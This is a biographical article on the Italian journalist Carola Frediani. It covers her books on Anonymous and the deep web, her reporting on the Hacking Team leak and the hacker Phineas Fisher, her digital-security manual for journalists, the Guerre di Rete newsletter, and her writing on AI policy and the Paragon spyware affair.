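# Carola Frediani, Italian technology journalist and founder of Guerre di Rete

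## Reporting and books on hacking, 2000 to 2018

Carola Frediani, who died in June 2026 at 51, was an Italian journalist and author who wrote about hacking, surveillance and digital rights, such as online privacy and free expression. She moved into digital security after eighteen years in journalism, and she founded Guerre di Rete ("Network Wars"), a newsletter that later became a news site. In *The internet as a battlefield*, the political cartoonist Costantini (2026) writes that she mattered because she treated the internet as a political space, full of conflicts and economic interests, and made it understandable to people outside the field.

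### Totem, Effecinque and freelance work

Frediani, a native of Genoa, earned a degree in Italian literature at the city's university and a master's in the same subject at the University of Pittsburgh, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), her last employer. In 2000 she joined Totem, a small Genoa agency that produced journalism for the web, and she stayed for almost ten years. Franco Carlini, who ran the agency, was one of the first Italian journalists to cover the internet, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Farewell to Carola Frediani, pioneer of digital journalism*. Bassani (2026), in *Si è spenta Carola Frediani, voce di riferimento del giornalismo italiano*, counts Totem among the first Italian ventures to examine the internet's effects on society.

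In 2010 Frediani and her partners started Effecinque, a journalism agency that supplied content and digital products to clients, tried out new formats and tested uses of social media for news. Bassani and Il Sole 24 Ore credit her with founding it, but *Carola Frediani*, her biography for the conference organiser Personal Democracy, describes it as "co-founded", and Human Rights Watch also mentions other colleagues.

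She also freelanced while working at the agency. She had written extensively for the daily Corriere della Sera and for Sky.it, and by about 2014 she was writing regularly for the news magazine L'Espresso, Wired, the Genoa daily Il Secolo XIX, Pagina99 and TechPresident, an English-language site on technology and politics. The American outlets the Daily Dot and Motherboard also published her work. In those years she covered digital culture, privacy, the environment, hacking and hacktivism, which means breaking into or disrupting computer systems for a political cause. Hacktivism became the subject of her first book.

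### *Dentro Anonymous* and *Deep Web*

In 2011, Frediani began writing articles about Anonymous, the best-known hacktivist movement of the early 2010s. Anonymous had no membership list or leadership. Its supporters shared a name and a symbol, the Guy Fawkes mask from *V for Vendetta*, and attacked websites or published stolen data in support of causes ranging from free expression to the Arab Spring. Informant published Frediani's e-book on the movement, *Dentro Anonymous* ("Inside Anonymous"), in 2012.

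*In chat con Anonymous* (Liberatore, 2013), an interview for the cultural magazine Doppiozero, covers how Frediani wrote her book on Anonymous. She wrote it in a few months, at night and in her spare time. She called the result long-form journalism, longer than an article and shorter than a book. It reconstructs particular operations, alternating between Italian and foreign ones, and tells them almost as spy stories. She thought plenty of people had already theorised about Anonymous, and she wanted to find out how it worked and who some of its protagonists were. She described this as a humbler approach, that of a reporter. She did part of her research in the chat channels where the activists met.

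She found young people there who were good with computers and liked to tinker, mixing with committed political activists they would probably never have met elsewhere. Most were between twenty and thirty. They shared a belief in the free circulation of knowledge and did not take themselves too seriously, so a campaign could move back and forth between social protest and biting jokes. Frediani saw this as a radical democracy without ranks, with the same structure as the network it ran on. She said the mix sometimes turned out badly and sometimes produced very interesting results.

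The lack of leaders also explains much of what she disliked about Anonymous. No one could set rules on which targets were fair or what data to publish, so practice varied between campaigns. Her main example was the campaign against child abuse images. She distinguished between attacking a file-sharing network that carried such material and publishing the personal details of people whom the activists merely suspected of using it. She called the second vigilantism, because those people enjoyed no presumption of innocence and had no real means of reply.

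Her second objection concerned leaks. Activists told her that they preferred to put everything online and trust that things would sort themselves out in time, and some added that if they held back, someone less scrupulous would publish anyway. Frediani considered leaking a formidable tool that made news and annoyed the powerful, but she thought it could degenerate into a stream of data that nobody understood. She also thought some leaks were little more than a show of force, in which hackers broke into a database and released whatever they found. She thought better of Par:AnoIA, a group close to Anonymous that published leaked material and also invited volunteers to help analyse it.

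Asked whether Anonymous had done any good, Frediani said yes, with reservations about some of its results and some of the people involved. She said it had sided with the weak and got people talking about privacy and online profiling when most people did not yet care about either. She would not predict the future of the movement, which arrests and convictions had already quietened by early 2013. The book is hard to describe as either for or against Anonymous, and her reservations about raw leaks became much more important two years later.

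Her second book, *Deep Web*, was published by Quintadicopertina in June 2014, and Stampa Alternativa published a new edition in 2016. The deep web is the part of the web that search engines can't reach. Most of it is mundane, such as private mailboxes, company databases and pages behind a password. A small part, usually called the dark web, consists of sites that open only with special software such as Tor, which hides the location of both the visitor and the site. Journalists often use the two terms interchangeably. The book's subtitle translates as "The net beyond Google: characters, stories and places of the deep internet", which suggests the preference for people and episodes over theory that she had described to Liberatore.

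### La Stampa and the Hacking Team leak

In 2015 Frediani joined La Stampa, the Turin daily, as social media editor. She soon moved to reporting on computer security, hacking, surveillance and digital rights, and by September 2017 she was on the paper's investigations desk. The Italian Coalition for Civil Liberties and Rights gave her its journalism award in 2015, and La Stampa gave her its Igor Man award for cybercrime reporting in 2016.

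The largest story of those years was the leak of internal files from Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to governments. Spyware is software that someone secretly installs on a device to read its messages, files or location, and the trade in it was still obscure. In August 2014 an unknown hacker broke into Hacking Team's German-British competitor, Gamma Group, copied 40 gigabytes of its files and mocked it from a fake Twitter account. The hacker took the name Phineas Fisher, a play on Gamma's product FinFisher. In the early hours of 5 July 2015, Phineas Fisher, who had taken over Hacking Team's Twitter account, posted in the company's name that since it had nothing to hide, it was publishing its emails, files and source code. The post linked to 400 gigabytes of internal material.

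The hacker got in on 22 May through an outdated firewall and remote-access system that the company had left running, according to Motherboard's *Hacking Team Hacker Phineas Fisher Has Gotten Away With It*, which draws on sealed court documents. By 6 June the hacker was inside the two system administrators' computers and had copied 290 gigabytes. The spyware's source code was on a separate network, but staff had built a bridge to it so that they could manage it without walking to another floor. The hacker used the bridge to reach that network on 21 June and took the code on 4 July. A former chief technology officer told investigators that the company had neglected its own security in favour of business.

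Within the year, La Stampa and 40k published a book by Frediani and her co-authors, *Attacco ai pirati* ("Attack on the Pirates"), with a subtitle offering all the secrets of the "Italian datagate". Others soon used it as a source. Pierozzi's *Il caso ‘Hacking Team’* (2017), a University of Florence paper on intelligence agencies and private contractors, relies on it for several basic facts about the company.

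Hacking Team's spyware, Remote Control System, infected a target's computer, phone or tablet when the target opened an email or downloaded a file. It then sent screenshots, emails, chats and conversations to a remote server controlled by the client. The tool was sophisticated, but Hacking Team had made it simple enough to operate that officers with no computing background could learn it in a two-week course. By the authors' account, the company had become a "monopolist" among Italian police forces. The breach of a private firm became an affair of state because Italy's police and secret services had come to depend on one supplier, which had lost control of its code. The parliamentary committee that oversees the secret services heard from the chief of police, the heads of the Carabinieri and the Guardia di Finanza, and the minister of justice.

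The leak also exposed the company's customer list. Pierozzi names Bahrain, Egypt, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Uzbekistan and Morocco among the authoritarian buyers, and cites a researcher at Citizen Lab, a surveillance research centre at the University of Toronto, who counted 21 undemocratic countries in all. Sales to Sudan raised the question of whether the company had broken United Nations sanctions, although its published customer policy ruled out sales to governments blacklisted by the UN, the European Union or the United States. Later that July, Maurizi (2015) interviewed the American security expert Bruce Schneier for L'Espresso in *Bruce Schneier*. He said the documents also showed that Hacking Team had built hidden access into its software without telling the governments that bought it. Espionage scandals followed as far away as Cyprus and South Korea, according to Associated Press' *Italian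 prosecutors seek to shelve Hacking Team breach case*.

*Attacco ai pirati* also examined at length what sort of organisation Hacking Team was. The company behaved like an ordinary business that would sell to nearly anyone, but its chief executive, David Vincenzetti, also presented it as a national asset. In November 2014, when the economic development ministry wanted the company to seek permission before exporting, he warned a general in the foreign intelligence service that Italy would struggle to rebuild such a team if the company disappeared. In other emails that month, he wrote of applying as much pressure as possible and, after the company received a temporary exemption, of having mobilised so many parties that it was unclear whose pressure had worked.

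The ministry granted the company a general export licence in March 2015 and withdrew it on 31 March 2016. Pierozzi thinks it very likely that public anger over Giulio Regeni, an Italian researcher murdered in Egypt, played a part in the withdrawal, since Egyptian intelligence had been a customer. Pierozzi singles out a La Stampa article, without naming its writer, among the coverage that drew attention to this link. The article appeared on 7 April, a week after the withdrawal, so it could not have influenced the decision.

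The 400-gigabyte leak, released without sorting or explanation, was the kind Frediani had worried about in the Doppiozero interview. A book that took readers through the company, its product and its clients could address part of that worry. It could not undo the release of the source code, and Motherboard reported that criminals and government hackers had since used parts of it. Phineas Fisher was unrepentant, and told Motherboard that the real danger lay in the government hacking tools that were still secret.

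### The search for Phineas Fisher

Frediani kept following the hacker Phineas Fisher in La Stampa, and later retold the story for the news site Valigia Blu. She describes one episode in *L'hacker antisistema che vuole portare la lotta di classe online*. In May 2016 Phineas Fisher had published data from the union of the Catalan police. On 31 January 2017 that force raided three people and announced that it had caught the culprits. Within hours and over the following days, several journalists, including Frediani, received messages from the email account that Phineas Fisher had always used. The writer said they were free and well, and had come back online only because the police were claiming an arrest. They explained that they had closed their Twitter and Reddit accounts earlier because they disliked people who accumulate "social capital", and that the strain of a double life had brought on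 depression.

Frediani reported the story in La Stampa but did not treat the emails as proof that the police were wrong. She reasoned that the writer was either Phineas Fisher or someone to whom Phineas Fisher had given the account. Evidence of a Catalan connection later grew stronger. Spanish investigators came to suspect a group with ties to radical social movements, and a Barcelona journalist disclosed having corresponded with the hacker in Catalan too good to be machine translation.

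The second episode involved a car salesman in Nashville, Tennessee. When Italian prosecutors asked to close their inquiry in December 2017, it emerged that they had traced bitcoin payments from servers used in the Hacking Team attack to the man, who was about thirty. Frediani contacted him on social media, and he told her that he had sold cars since he was fifteen and had used bitcoin to buy drugs on the dark web. The FBI ruled him out. Motherboard later offered a likely explanation. Phineas Fisher claimed to have stolen the man's bitcoins by hacking the website that sold them, and supported the claim with details from the court file that were not yet public. A judge closed the Italian case in July 2018. She also cleared five former employees whom Vincenzetti had accused, and found that the hacker's motives were "certainly political and ideological".

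Some observers had suspected from the start that a state intelligence service was behind the name Phineas Fisher. Frediani doubted it after reading the hacker's texts closely. States had posed as hacktivists before. Guccifer 2.0, for example, claimed to be a lone Romanian but turned out to be part of Russian intelligence. But she argued that such disguises were usually easy to see through once anyone examined the language, motives and content. Phineas Fisher's manifestos were full of consistent references to anarchist history, Latin American movements and old hacker culture, which a spy agency would have needed unprecedented effort to fake. This argument rests on plausibility and would be weaker if an agency did make that effort, but it agrees with what the Italian judge concluded from different evidence.

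### The Laterza book *Guerre di rete*

The difficulty of saying who was behind an attack is also a recurring theme in her next book, *Guerre di rete*. Published by Laterza, it is a journalist's account of cybercrime, cyberespionage, surveillance and privacy. It must have come out in 2017, because Nexa Center for Internet and Society's *Guerre di Rete* (2017), the announcement of a seminar that Frediani gave at the Polytechnic of Turin on 13 September 2017, already lists it as her latest book and gives that year of publication. Basili (2026), in *Ciao Carola*, dates it to 2018, the year of the newsletter that shares its name.

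The seminar had the same title as the book, and Frediani's argument is clearest in the seminar's outline. It starts with Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 after it had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Many regard Stuxnet as the first digital weapon because it destroyed machinery, whereas earlier state hacking had mostly stolen information. The outline then continues to the 2016 hacking of the US Democratic Party. According to Frediani, state-sponsored attacks multiplied over those years, and their purposes expanded from espionage to include sabotage and psychological warfare.

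Meanwhile, a criminal underworld was growing through the use of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. Frediani treated crime and state hacking as connected, since some criminal groups had ambiguous relations with governments. The events of 2017 supported this approach. Unidentified hackers had stolen attack tools from the US National Security Agency and put them online. Others then built them into WannaCry, which spread around the world in May and locked computers in hospitals and companies, and into NotPetya, which followed in June. NotPetya looked like ransomware but actually destroyed data. Offensive tools that governments buy or build may end up in anyone's hands, a problem the Hacking Team leak had already raised on a smaller scale.

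The outline ends with the questions of whether investigators can ever establish who carried out such attacks and, if this is how things stand, what people can do to defend their rights and security. The word "war" was itself open to dispute. The first item on the seminar's reading list was *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, in which the political scientist Thomas Rid argues that no cyberattack has met the definition of an act of war, and that sabotage, espionage and subversion are better names for what states do online. Frediani's own list of purposes is close to Rid's, and although her title is more dramatic than his, the conflicts she described mostly fall below the threshold of war.

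Outside her newspaper work, she moderated a discussion of cybersecurity at the G7 meetings in Turin in 2017 and taught at the University of Genoa as a contract lecturer.

In the summer of 2018, eighteen years after starting at Totem, Frediani decided to give up journalism as a profession, according to Basili, who gives no reason for the decision. That same summer, Frediani launched the newsletter Guerre di Rete, which she wrote in her spare time.

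## Security work and the building of Guerre di Rete, from 2018

Frediani moved into digital security, first as cybersecurity awareness manager at YNAP, the online fashion retailer behind Yoox and Net-a-Porter. She then joined the global security team at Amnesty International's international secretariat, and later the information security department of Human Rights Watch. Bassani lists these posts in that order, without dates.

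An awareness manager teaches employees with no interest in computing to spot fraudulent emails, report them quickly and stop reusing passwords, usually through courses and practice attacks. A retailer mostly fears criminals who want money or customer data. A human rights organisation also has to worry about governments that want to know who has been talking to its researchers. Its security staff have to think about witnesses' names, laptops that cross borders and colleagues whose phones a state may have infected. Basili writes that Frediani saw cybersecurity as the defence of vulnerable people, such as activists and communities under surveillance, as well as of systems and data.

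Hoepli published her book *#Cybercrime* in 2019, the year after she left La Stampa. Bassani counts it among Frediani's books on online crime and its political and social effects, a subject her Laterza book had also covered.

### A security manual for journalists and activists

*Manualetto di sicurezza digitale per giornalisti e attivisti* ("Little manual of digital security for journalists and activists"), an 87-page ebook from Guerre di Rete, is the best record of how Frediani taught security. It is credited to Frediani, Sonia Montegiove and Patrizio Tufarolo. Montegiove is a journalist and computer specialist on the site's editorial staff, and Tufarolo is a security professional. Frediani wrote the introduction and a passage on sources, and six other people wrote the rest. The ebook is undated, but it links to a Le Monde page of 9 November 2025 and describes Frediani's job in the present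 tense, so it dates from the last seven months of her life.

Frediani explained in the introduction that she called it a little manual because it was for beginners and because no manual could cover the subject fully or guarantee anyone's safety. She admitted that it left out physical danger, although physical and digital risks often collide. Carrying a phone may be dangerous in some places, but so may leaving it unattended in a hotel room. She also warned journalists to check how AI tools that transcribe interviews or summarise meetings handle data before giving them anything confidential.

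The advice runs from easy to hard, after an opening chapter on threat modelling by the investigative reporter Raffaele Angius. Threat modelling means working out who might attack you, how, and what they want, before choosing protections. Angius has readers list their accounts and devices, decide which data are most sensitive, and then ask who would want them and why. The answers change when a reporter takes on a more delicate investigation or travels to a riskier country. Angius argues that attackers have limited money and time and tend to use the cheapest method that works, so each added protection makes an attack more expensive and less likely.

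Tricking the target is often the cheapest way to install spyware. Angius describes an old technique that judicial authorities have used. The phone company deliberately disrupts the target's line, and when the target calls for help, the company sends a "self-configuring" message that is supposed to fix the fault. The link in the message installs the spyware.

Email comes next in the manual, because other accounts depend on it. Someone who gets into a mailbox can reset the passwords of linked services and delete the security alerts. For passwords, Montegiove starts with length, since each extra character gives an attacker more combinations to try. She passes on an expert's tip to use a sentence in the dialect of one's home town, because the ordinary dictionaries attackers use don't include dialect words. Every account needs its own password, so she recommends a password manager, a program that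 generates and stores them. She also drops the familiar rule of changing passwords every 90 days, which the US standards agency NIST no longer requires because people responded by choosing weaker ones.

Two-factor authentication adds a second proof of identity to the password, such as a code sent to a phone or a small hardware key. Montegiove ranks text-message codes lowest, because attackers can intercept them, then authenticator apps, with hardware keys and passkeys at the top. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays on the user's device, which signs the login request once the owner has unlocked it, so a fake website has no password to steal. Fake sites can still steal codes. In 2025 criminals could buy a kit, Sneaky 2FA, that showed victims a false Microsoft 365 login page and captured their codes in real time.

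Even so, Montegiove tells anyone without a second factor to start with codes sent by text message and improve later. Frediani agreed, but quoted the US cybersecurity agency's advice that people at risk of targeted attacks should not rely on these codes. Both treated weak protection that people would use as better than none.

Frediani's own passage, in a later chapter, deals with the "first contact problem". The email, call or social media message a source first sends a journalist leaves a trace that may expose the source if the story becomes important, even if the two later agree on a safer channel. The journalist can't solve this alone, because the source makes the first contact. Frediani therefore advised newsrooms to publicise every reasonably safe way of reaching them and to explain on the same page when to use each one. She praised the Guardian for its care on this point. It tells sources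 to create an email account solely for contacting the paper, on a computer that no one could easily link to them.

She also warned that a paper letter can give a false sense of safety. Reality Winner, an American intelligence contractor, mailed a secret document to the press and was later arrested. The printout carried invisible dots that recorded when and where she printed it. Journalists could be careless too. Frediani recalled that in 2013 Glenn Greenwald nearly lost Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance because he did not use encryption.

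The advice further on about whether to switch off a phone depends on whether the danger is a border guard or a remote intruder, so the reader needs the threat model from the opening chapter to apply it. Rosita Rijtano, a journalist who wrote three of the chapters, tells travellers in authoritarian countries to switch off a phone before parting with it, because some encryption keys stay in memory after the phone is first unlocked, and an examiner may be able to extract data. Someone who suspects spyware should instead leave the phone on, remove the SIM card and turn off wi-fi and Bluetooth, because a restart wipes memory that may hold evidence of the attack.

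Individual precautions offer limited protection against the most expensive tools. Some spyware is "zero-click", meaning it can infect a phone without the owner opening or tapping anything. Rijtano recommends Apple's Lockdown Mode, which disables many functions that attackers exploit. But she concedes that people can hardly protect themselves once a state's intelligence service targets them, and she thinks the last defence against such abuse is political.

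### From a weekly email to a news site

By 2021, the weekly Guerre di Rete email newsletter also had a podcast version, which usually came out on Mondays. In *Quel video su Regeni*, Frediani (2021) also mentions Chat di Rete, an interview podcast she presented with Vincenzo Tiani about every two weeks. The podcasts had paused by November 2024.

The larger change came in March 2022 with the launch of GuerrediRete.it, a news site linked to the newsletter. Its first articles covered state-run trolls, hardware flaws, the metaverse, and the algorithms that manage delivery riders. Frediani built the site with Cyber Saiyan, an Italian non-profit association of security professionals, and Tufarolo was active in both Cyber Saiyan and Guerre di Rete. Frediani called herself a co-founder in her author's note for the manual, and the whole team explained in the launch video how the project had begun.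 It therefore seems fairest to credit a group, with Frediani at its centre.

It is less clear whether Guerre di Rete was itself an association. A week after announcing the site, Frediani (2022) described it in *Tracce di "cyberwar"* as the result of a partnership between "this association" and Cyber Saiyan, which suggests that Guerre di Rete had its own legal body. But Bassani and Basili mention only one association, Cyber Saiyan, and in later issues Frediani called Guerre di Rete a non-profit project run by volunteers.

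The newsletter was free and never accepted sponsors or advertising. Readers paid for it through donations and three fundraising campaigns. The first had ended by May 2021, and by March 2022 Frediani was publishing a list of more than 500 donors. The third began in autumn 2025 and invited readers to become "Editori di Rete" ("Network Publishers"). Frediani (2025), in *Il mistero dei droni sugli aeroporti*, reported that it had raised over €10,000 from hundreds of people within days but had not yet reached its first target. The money was for the newsletter, the site, ebooks, live online events and an English edition. The campaign was still open when Guerre di Rete's *Il riepilogo del mese* (2025) appeared at the end of October.

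This arrangement kept advertisers and owners out of editorial decisions. Frediani was still not a neutral observer of everything she covered, because Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch both campaign on surveillance, one of her main subjects.

She reported that the newsletter had more than 10,000 subscribers in March 2022, more than 11,000 in February 2023 (*Un anno di guerra cyber*, 2023), over 14,000 in November 2024 (*Trump tech policy*, 2024) and 15,000 in October 2025. It gained its first 10,000 subscribers in under four years and about 5,000 more in the next three and a half. She pointed out that these figures understated the readership, because she also published each issue online. In October 2025 the standard text at the foot of the newsletter still gave the figure of 14,000, which Basili repeats.

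The English edition, Digital Conflicts, started in early 2024. Frediani produced it with Andrea Signorelli and planned to publish twice a month. It mainly adapted the Italian newsletter for foreign readers, with particular attention to Europe. Its entry in Reletter, a newsletter directory, shows only 24 issues. The latest, on the spyware company Paragon, has nearly the same title as an Italian issue of June 2025. At two a month there would have been more than thirty by then, so the edition evidently fell behind schedule, and it may have stopped after that issue.

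### Handling uncertain stories

Basili calls the editorial method "slow journalism", which meant making sense of events instead of chasing each day's news. A typical issue opened with one long analysis, followed by shorter items and links. Frediani did some original reporting, but much of her work was comparing what other outlets had published, crediting them and pointing out the gaps.

Issue 104, of 2 May 2021, for example, covered *The Story of Regeni*, an anonymous film that appeared online a few days before four Egyptian security agents were due in an Italian court. The preliminary hearing, set for 29 April, concerned the kidnapping, torture and murder of Giulio Regeni. The film looked like a professional documentary and included interviews with two former Italian ministers and a retired general. It cast suspicion on Regeni and cleared the Egyptian military, contradicting five years of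 Italian investigation. Frediani called it an operation of propaganda and misdirection.

She then reconstructed how the film had spread. Someone opened a YouTube channel on 22 April and posted it there on 26 April. A Facebook page with the same name bought advertisements aimed at Italians, and between 27 and 30 April several Egyptian Twitter accounts promoted the film as a revealing investigation. The channel and the page then disappeared. At about the same time, the Egyptian channel TeN TV began advertising the film under its own logo. Frediani cited earlier descriptions of TeN TV as close to, or controlled by, the Egyptian intelligence services.

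The interviews were harder to explain. The man who conducted them told Wired Italia that he had only asked the questions he was sent. One of the former ministers, Elisabetta Trenta, told la Repubblica that the crew had claimed to work for the Saudi broadcaster Al Arabiya and had promised not to discuss Regeni. The general had apparently been told a different story, involving Al Jazeera. Frediani also noticed that another documentary, in which witnesses accused the Egyptian military, had aired on 22 April, the day the YouTube channel opened. The timing made the film look like a reply to a rival broadcast as well as an attempt to influence the hearing.

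Frediani considered TeN TV's role established. She did not settle how the film had first been distributed or how its makers had fooled such prominent people. Most of the facts came from Wired Italia and la Repubblica. She put them in order and kept the finding about the broadcaster separate from the open questions.

She did more of her own reporting on the satellite failure that coincided with Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Tens of thousands of modems on a network owned by the American company Viasat stopped working across Europe, and a German company lost remote contact with nearly 6,000 wind turbines, which kept running. Frediani obtained an email in which an Italian provider told customers they would need new modems, and she spoke to one of those affected. She thought the failure might prove to be one of the war's most significant cyber incidents if investigators confirmed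 that one side in the conflict was responsible.

She still put "cyberwar" in quotation marks, even though Thomas Rid, who had earlier argued that cyberwar would not take place, now wrote that it had arrived. In her view, open war removes some of the advantages of hacking, such as secrecy and deniability, and fast-moving fighting leaves little time to prepare sophisticated attacks. This helped explain why the digital side of the invasion had so far done less damage than many outsiders expected.

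Issue 212, of 5 October 2025, covered weeks of reported drone sightings near airports and military bases in northern Europe. Copenhagen airport closed for almost four hours on 22 September. Munich suspended flights on the evening of 2 October, with 17 cancellations and 15 diversions, and more sightings followed over the next two days. Danish police spoke of large drones flown by a skilled operator, and some officials loosely linked the sightings to confirmed Russian incursions into NATO airspace. But in almost every case nobody had identified, found or intercepted a drone. Frediani told confused readers that it was certainly not their fault.

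She found that specialist drone websites were more cautious than the authorities. Dronewatch argued that the object over Copenhagen was almost certainly a local company's small plane. DroneXL found the Danish and Norwegian reports more credible and was more sceptical about Munich. There were also precedents for false alarms. Reports of drones stopped hundreds of flights at London's Gatwick airport in 2018, but no one confirmed that the drones existed. After thousands of sightings in and around New Jersey in late 2024, federal investigators concluded that most were crewed aircraft flying legally.

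Without choosing between the specialists, Frediani concluded that the cases might have different explanations and that there was too little information to say what people had seen. She was more definite that civil aviation was vulnerable whether or not the drones were real, because even an unconfirmed sighting could stop flights. She also noted that the reports had sped up a European debate about air defence, including a proposed "drone wall" along the EU's eastern border, before anyone had established what was flying over the airports.

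## Writing on AI and surveillance, 2023 to 2026

In her last three years Frediani wrote often about artificial intelligence, usually in short newsletter items that summarised other outlets' reporting and added a sentence or two of her own. Guerre di Rete published its first ebook, *Generazione AI* ("Generation AI"), in September 2023. It was free and covered recent developments in AI.

### The debate over AI rules

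On 10 November 2023 Frediani spoke at Glocal, a journalism festival in Varese, on a panel titled "European rules on artificial intelligence and journalism" (VareseNews, 2023). The European Union was then in the last weeks of negotiating the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, told the audience that governments still disagreed about whether to ban some uses, including indiscriminate surveillance, predictive policing and software that reads emotions in workplaces and schools.

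In remarks quoted in VareseNews' *Intelligenza artificiale* (2023), Frediani said the past year's debate about AI had been very polarised, citing the United States and Britain as examples. On one side was hype about each new tool, some of it commercial. On the other were "existential" fears that AI systems might become powerful enough to escape human control. She did not call those fears false, but she pointed out that researchers disagreed about them. She wanted a more open discussion, free of both excesses, including in the media.

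Bassani writes that Frediani wanted attention to move to the concrete questions of regulation. The remarks VareseNews printed at the time don't include that phrase, though it fits a panel on the AI Act.

People who worry about extreme risks reply that these are also a concrete matter for regulation. They could cite the Bletchley Declaration, which accepts that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments had signed it in Britain the week before, as VareseNews' *Intelligenza artificiale, Harari* (2023) noted.

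Frediani also took part in panels on AI at the annual International Journalism Festival in Perugia. According to the festival's descriptions, one panel was about what it means to call AI ethical and responsible, who should judge that, and whether Europe, the United States and China have any common ground. Another was about the rivalry between the three powers and the competing needs to innovate and to regulate.

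### Trump's technology policy, November 2024

Issue 195 of the newsletter came out on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won his second term. It covered what the new administration might do about online platforms, cybersecurity, AI and cryptocurrencies. Frediani credited nearly all the predictions to think tanks, news sites or unnamed "observers".

She began with the platforms, because the EU had been putting pressure on American companies all year. That same week, the European Commission fined Meta almost €800 million for tying its Marketplace service to Facebook. It had fined Apple €1.84 billion in March over music streaming, and in July it had reached a preliminary view that the blue ticks on X, Elon Musk's social network, misled users because anyone could buy one. Some observers expected relations with Trump to sour quickly if the EU fined X.

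Frediani thought the tacit transatlantic agreement on regulating big technology companies, which had begun to take shape under Joe Biden, might now fall apart. Technology executives, including some who had once kept their distance from Trump, had rushed to congratulate him. She wrote that they might have done so because they feared reprisals, but perhaps also because they hoped for an ally against European regulation.

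She reported a widespread expectation that Trump would cancel Biden's executive order on AI. The measures most at risk were those protecting workers, consumers and civil rights. She was less sure what would happen to the rule requiring large developers to report to the government on their models. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made a less accurate forecast, that Trump would probably tighten the AI export restrictions Biden had used to keep the most advanced chips from China. In December 2025 Trump instead agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, which is more powerful than the chips Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's rules.

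Some observers also thought Trump might remove spyware companies such as NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, from a trade blacklist. The Biden administration had put NSO on the list, and the company had already been lobbying Republicans.

Her own opinions are easier to find in the shorter items. One concerned Whisper, an OpenAI program that turns speech into text and sometimes invents words nobody said. OpenAI advised against using it in high-risk settings, but the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 doctors and 40 health systems had started using a medical version from the company Nabla to transcribe and summarise conversations with patients. Frediani was most astonished that nobody could check Nabla's transcripts against the original recordings, because the company deleted the audio for "data safety".

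Another item covered software that estimates whether a defendant will return to court or commit another offence. A study in the journal *Social Problems* found that American judges used the scores selectively, often to justify a decision they already wanted to make. Frediani warned that the study rested on interviews with about thirty judges and that its results were fairly nuanced, but she found this opportunistic use interesting and thought it deserved much more research.

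In the same issue she recommended the first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, calling it a must for anyone working on AI governance. The draft listed loss of control among the risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. A year earlier, in Varese, she had described the fear of losing control of AI as one extreme of an overheated debate.

### The Paragon case

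In *Perché (il caso) Paragon è persistente*, the main article of issue 207 (16 June 2025), Frediani (2025) returned to the Italian state's use of commercial spyware, a subject she had covered since the Hacking Team leak. She compared the Paragon affair to a virus that reappears just when it seems to be gone. Paragon is an Israeli company that sells spyware called Graphite only to governments. At the end of January 2025, WhatsApp had warned dozens of users in Europe that someone had targeted them with Graphite. They included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, and activists from Mediterranea Saving Humans, an Italian organisation that rescues migrants at sea.

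On 4 June Copasir, the parliamentary committee that oversees the secret services, reported that Paragon had supplied Graphite to Italy's domestic and foreign intelligence agencies, AISI and AISE, from 2023. It said the Italian version could not switch on a phone's microphone or camera, but gave operators access to encrypted messages. The spyware entered phones through a flaw in WhatsApp that Meta, the app's owner, closed in December 2024.

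The committee confirmed that the services had used Graphite against two leading figures in Mediterranea, Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia. The services had first tapped Casarini's phone for some months in 2019 and 2020, then ran a second operation against him from May 2020 to May 2024, under three governments. The current government authorised the use of Graphite in September 2024. Paragon's contract prohibited using Graphite against journalists and human rights activists. The committee heard that this prohibition did not apply because the services had targeted the men over activities possibly connected with irregular immigration, not as activists. It concluded that the operations were lawful.

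Frediani accepted that the procedure was in order from the authorities' standpoint, but treated the political question as separate. She suggested that one might find it questionable to intercept the communications of people who rescue migrants, preventively and for years, and added that Italian politicians and newspapers seemed to take little interest.

The journalists' case was harder to resolve. Committee members had searched the agencies' Graphite database and audit log for Cancellato's number and found no sign that either agency had spied on him. But on 9 June Paragon told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that it had ended its Italian contracts because the authorities had refused a technical check that would have settled the matter. The committee strongly denied this the next day and offered to declassify the transcript of its hearing with the company. Sources at the department that coordinates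 the two agencies said Paragon had wanted to either run its own software on their systems or send in its staff. The agencies considered both options unacceptable.

Two days later Citizen Lab, the Toronto research centre that had also studied Hacking Team, published a forensic report on two other phones. One belonged to Ciro Pellegrino, another Fanpage journalist, whom Apple had alerted at the end of April, and the other to a prominent European journalist who wanted to remain anonymous.

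| Target | Evidence of spyware | Position of the Italian authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Casarini and Caccia | Forensic traces on both phones | Confirmed that the services used Graphite |
| Cancellato | WhatsApp alert, no forensic traces | No record in the agencies' logs |
| Pellegrino | Apple alert and forensic traces | No check mentioned in the committee's report |
| Anonymous European journalist | Forensic traces, with a link to the same Paragon customer as Pellegrino | None reported in Frediani's article |

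Frediani explained that the lack of traces on Cancellato's phone did not clear anyone of suspicion, because he used an Android device. Android keeps patchy records and may overwrite them, so an infection can leave nothing for an examiner to find. Pellegrino had an iPhone, on which traces are easier to find. Citizen Lab thought the targeting of two people in one small group of colleagues suggested an effort to target Fanpage itself.

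She then summed up the evidence. Meta, Apple and Citizen Lab, an independent laboratory, had all found signs that someone had targeted journalists with government spyware, and two of those journalists worked for Fanpage. The Italian intelligence services had the spyware but denied using it on journalists. She asked whether Meta, or even all three organizations, could have been wrong, and whether some foreign state was desperate to spy on Fanpage. She called it the puzzle of the summer and ended by asking whether the country could live with such doubts.

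These questions lead the reader to suspect the Italian services, but the evidence did not establish their involvement. Citizen Lab had linked Pellegrino and the anonymous journalist to the same Paragon customer without naming it. The committee's search of the logs was also evidence in the services' favour, at least in Cancellato's case. But Frediani reported that search in full and quoted the committee at length, so readers could weigh her suspicion against that evidence.

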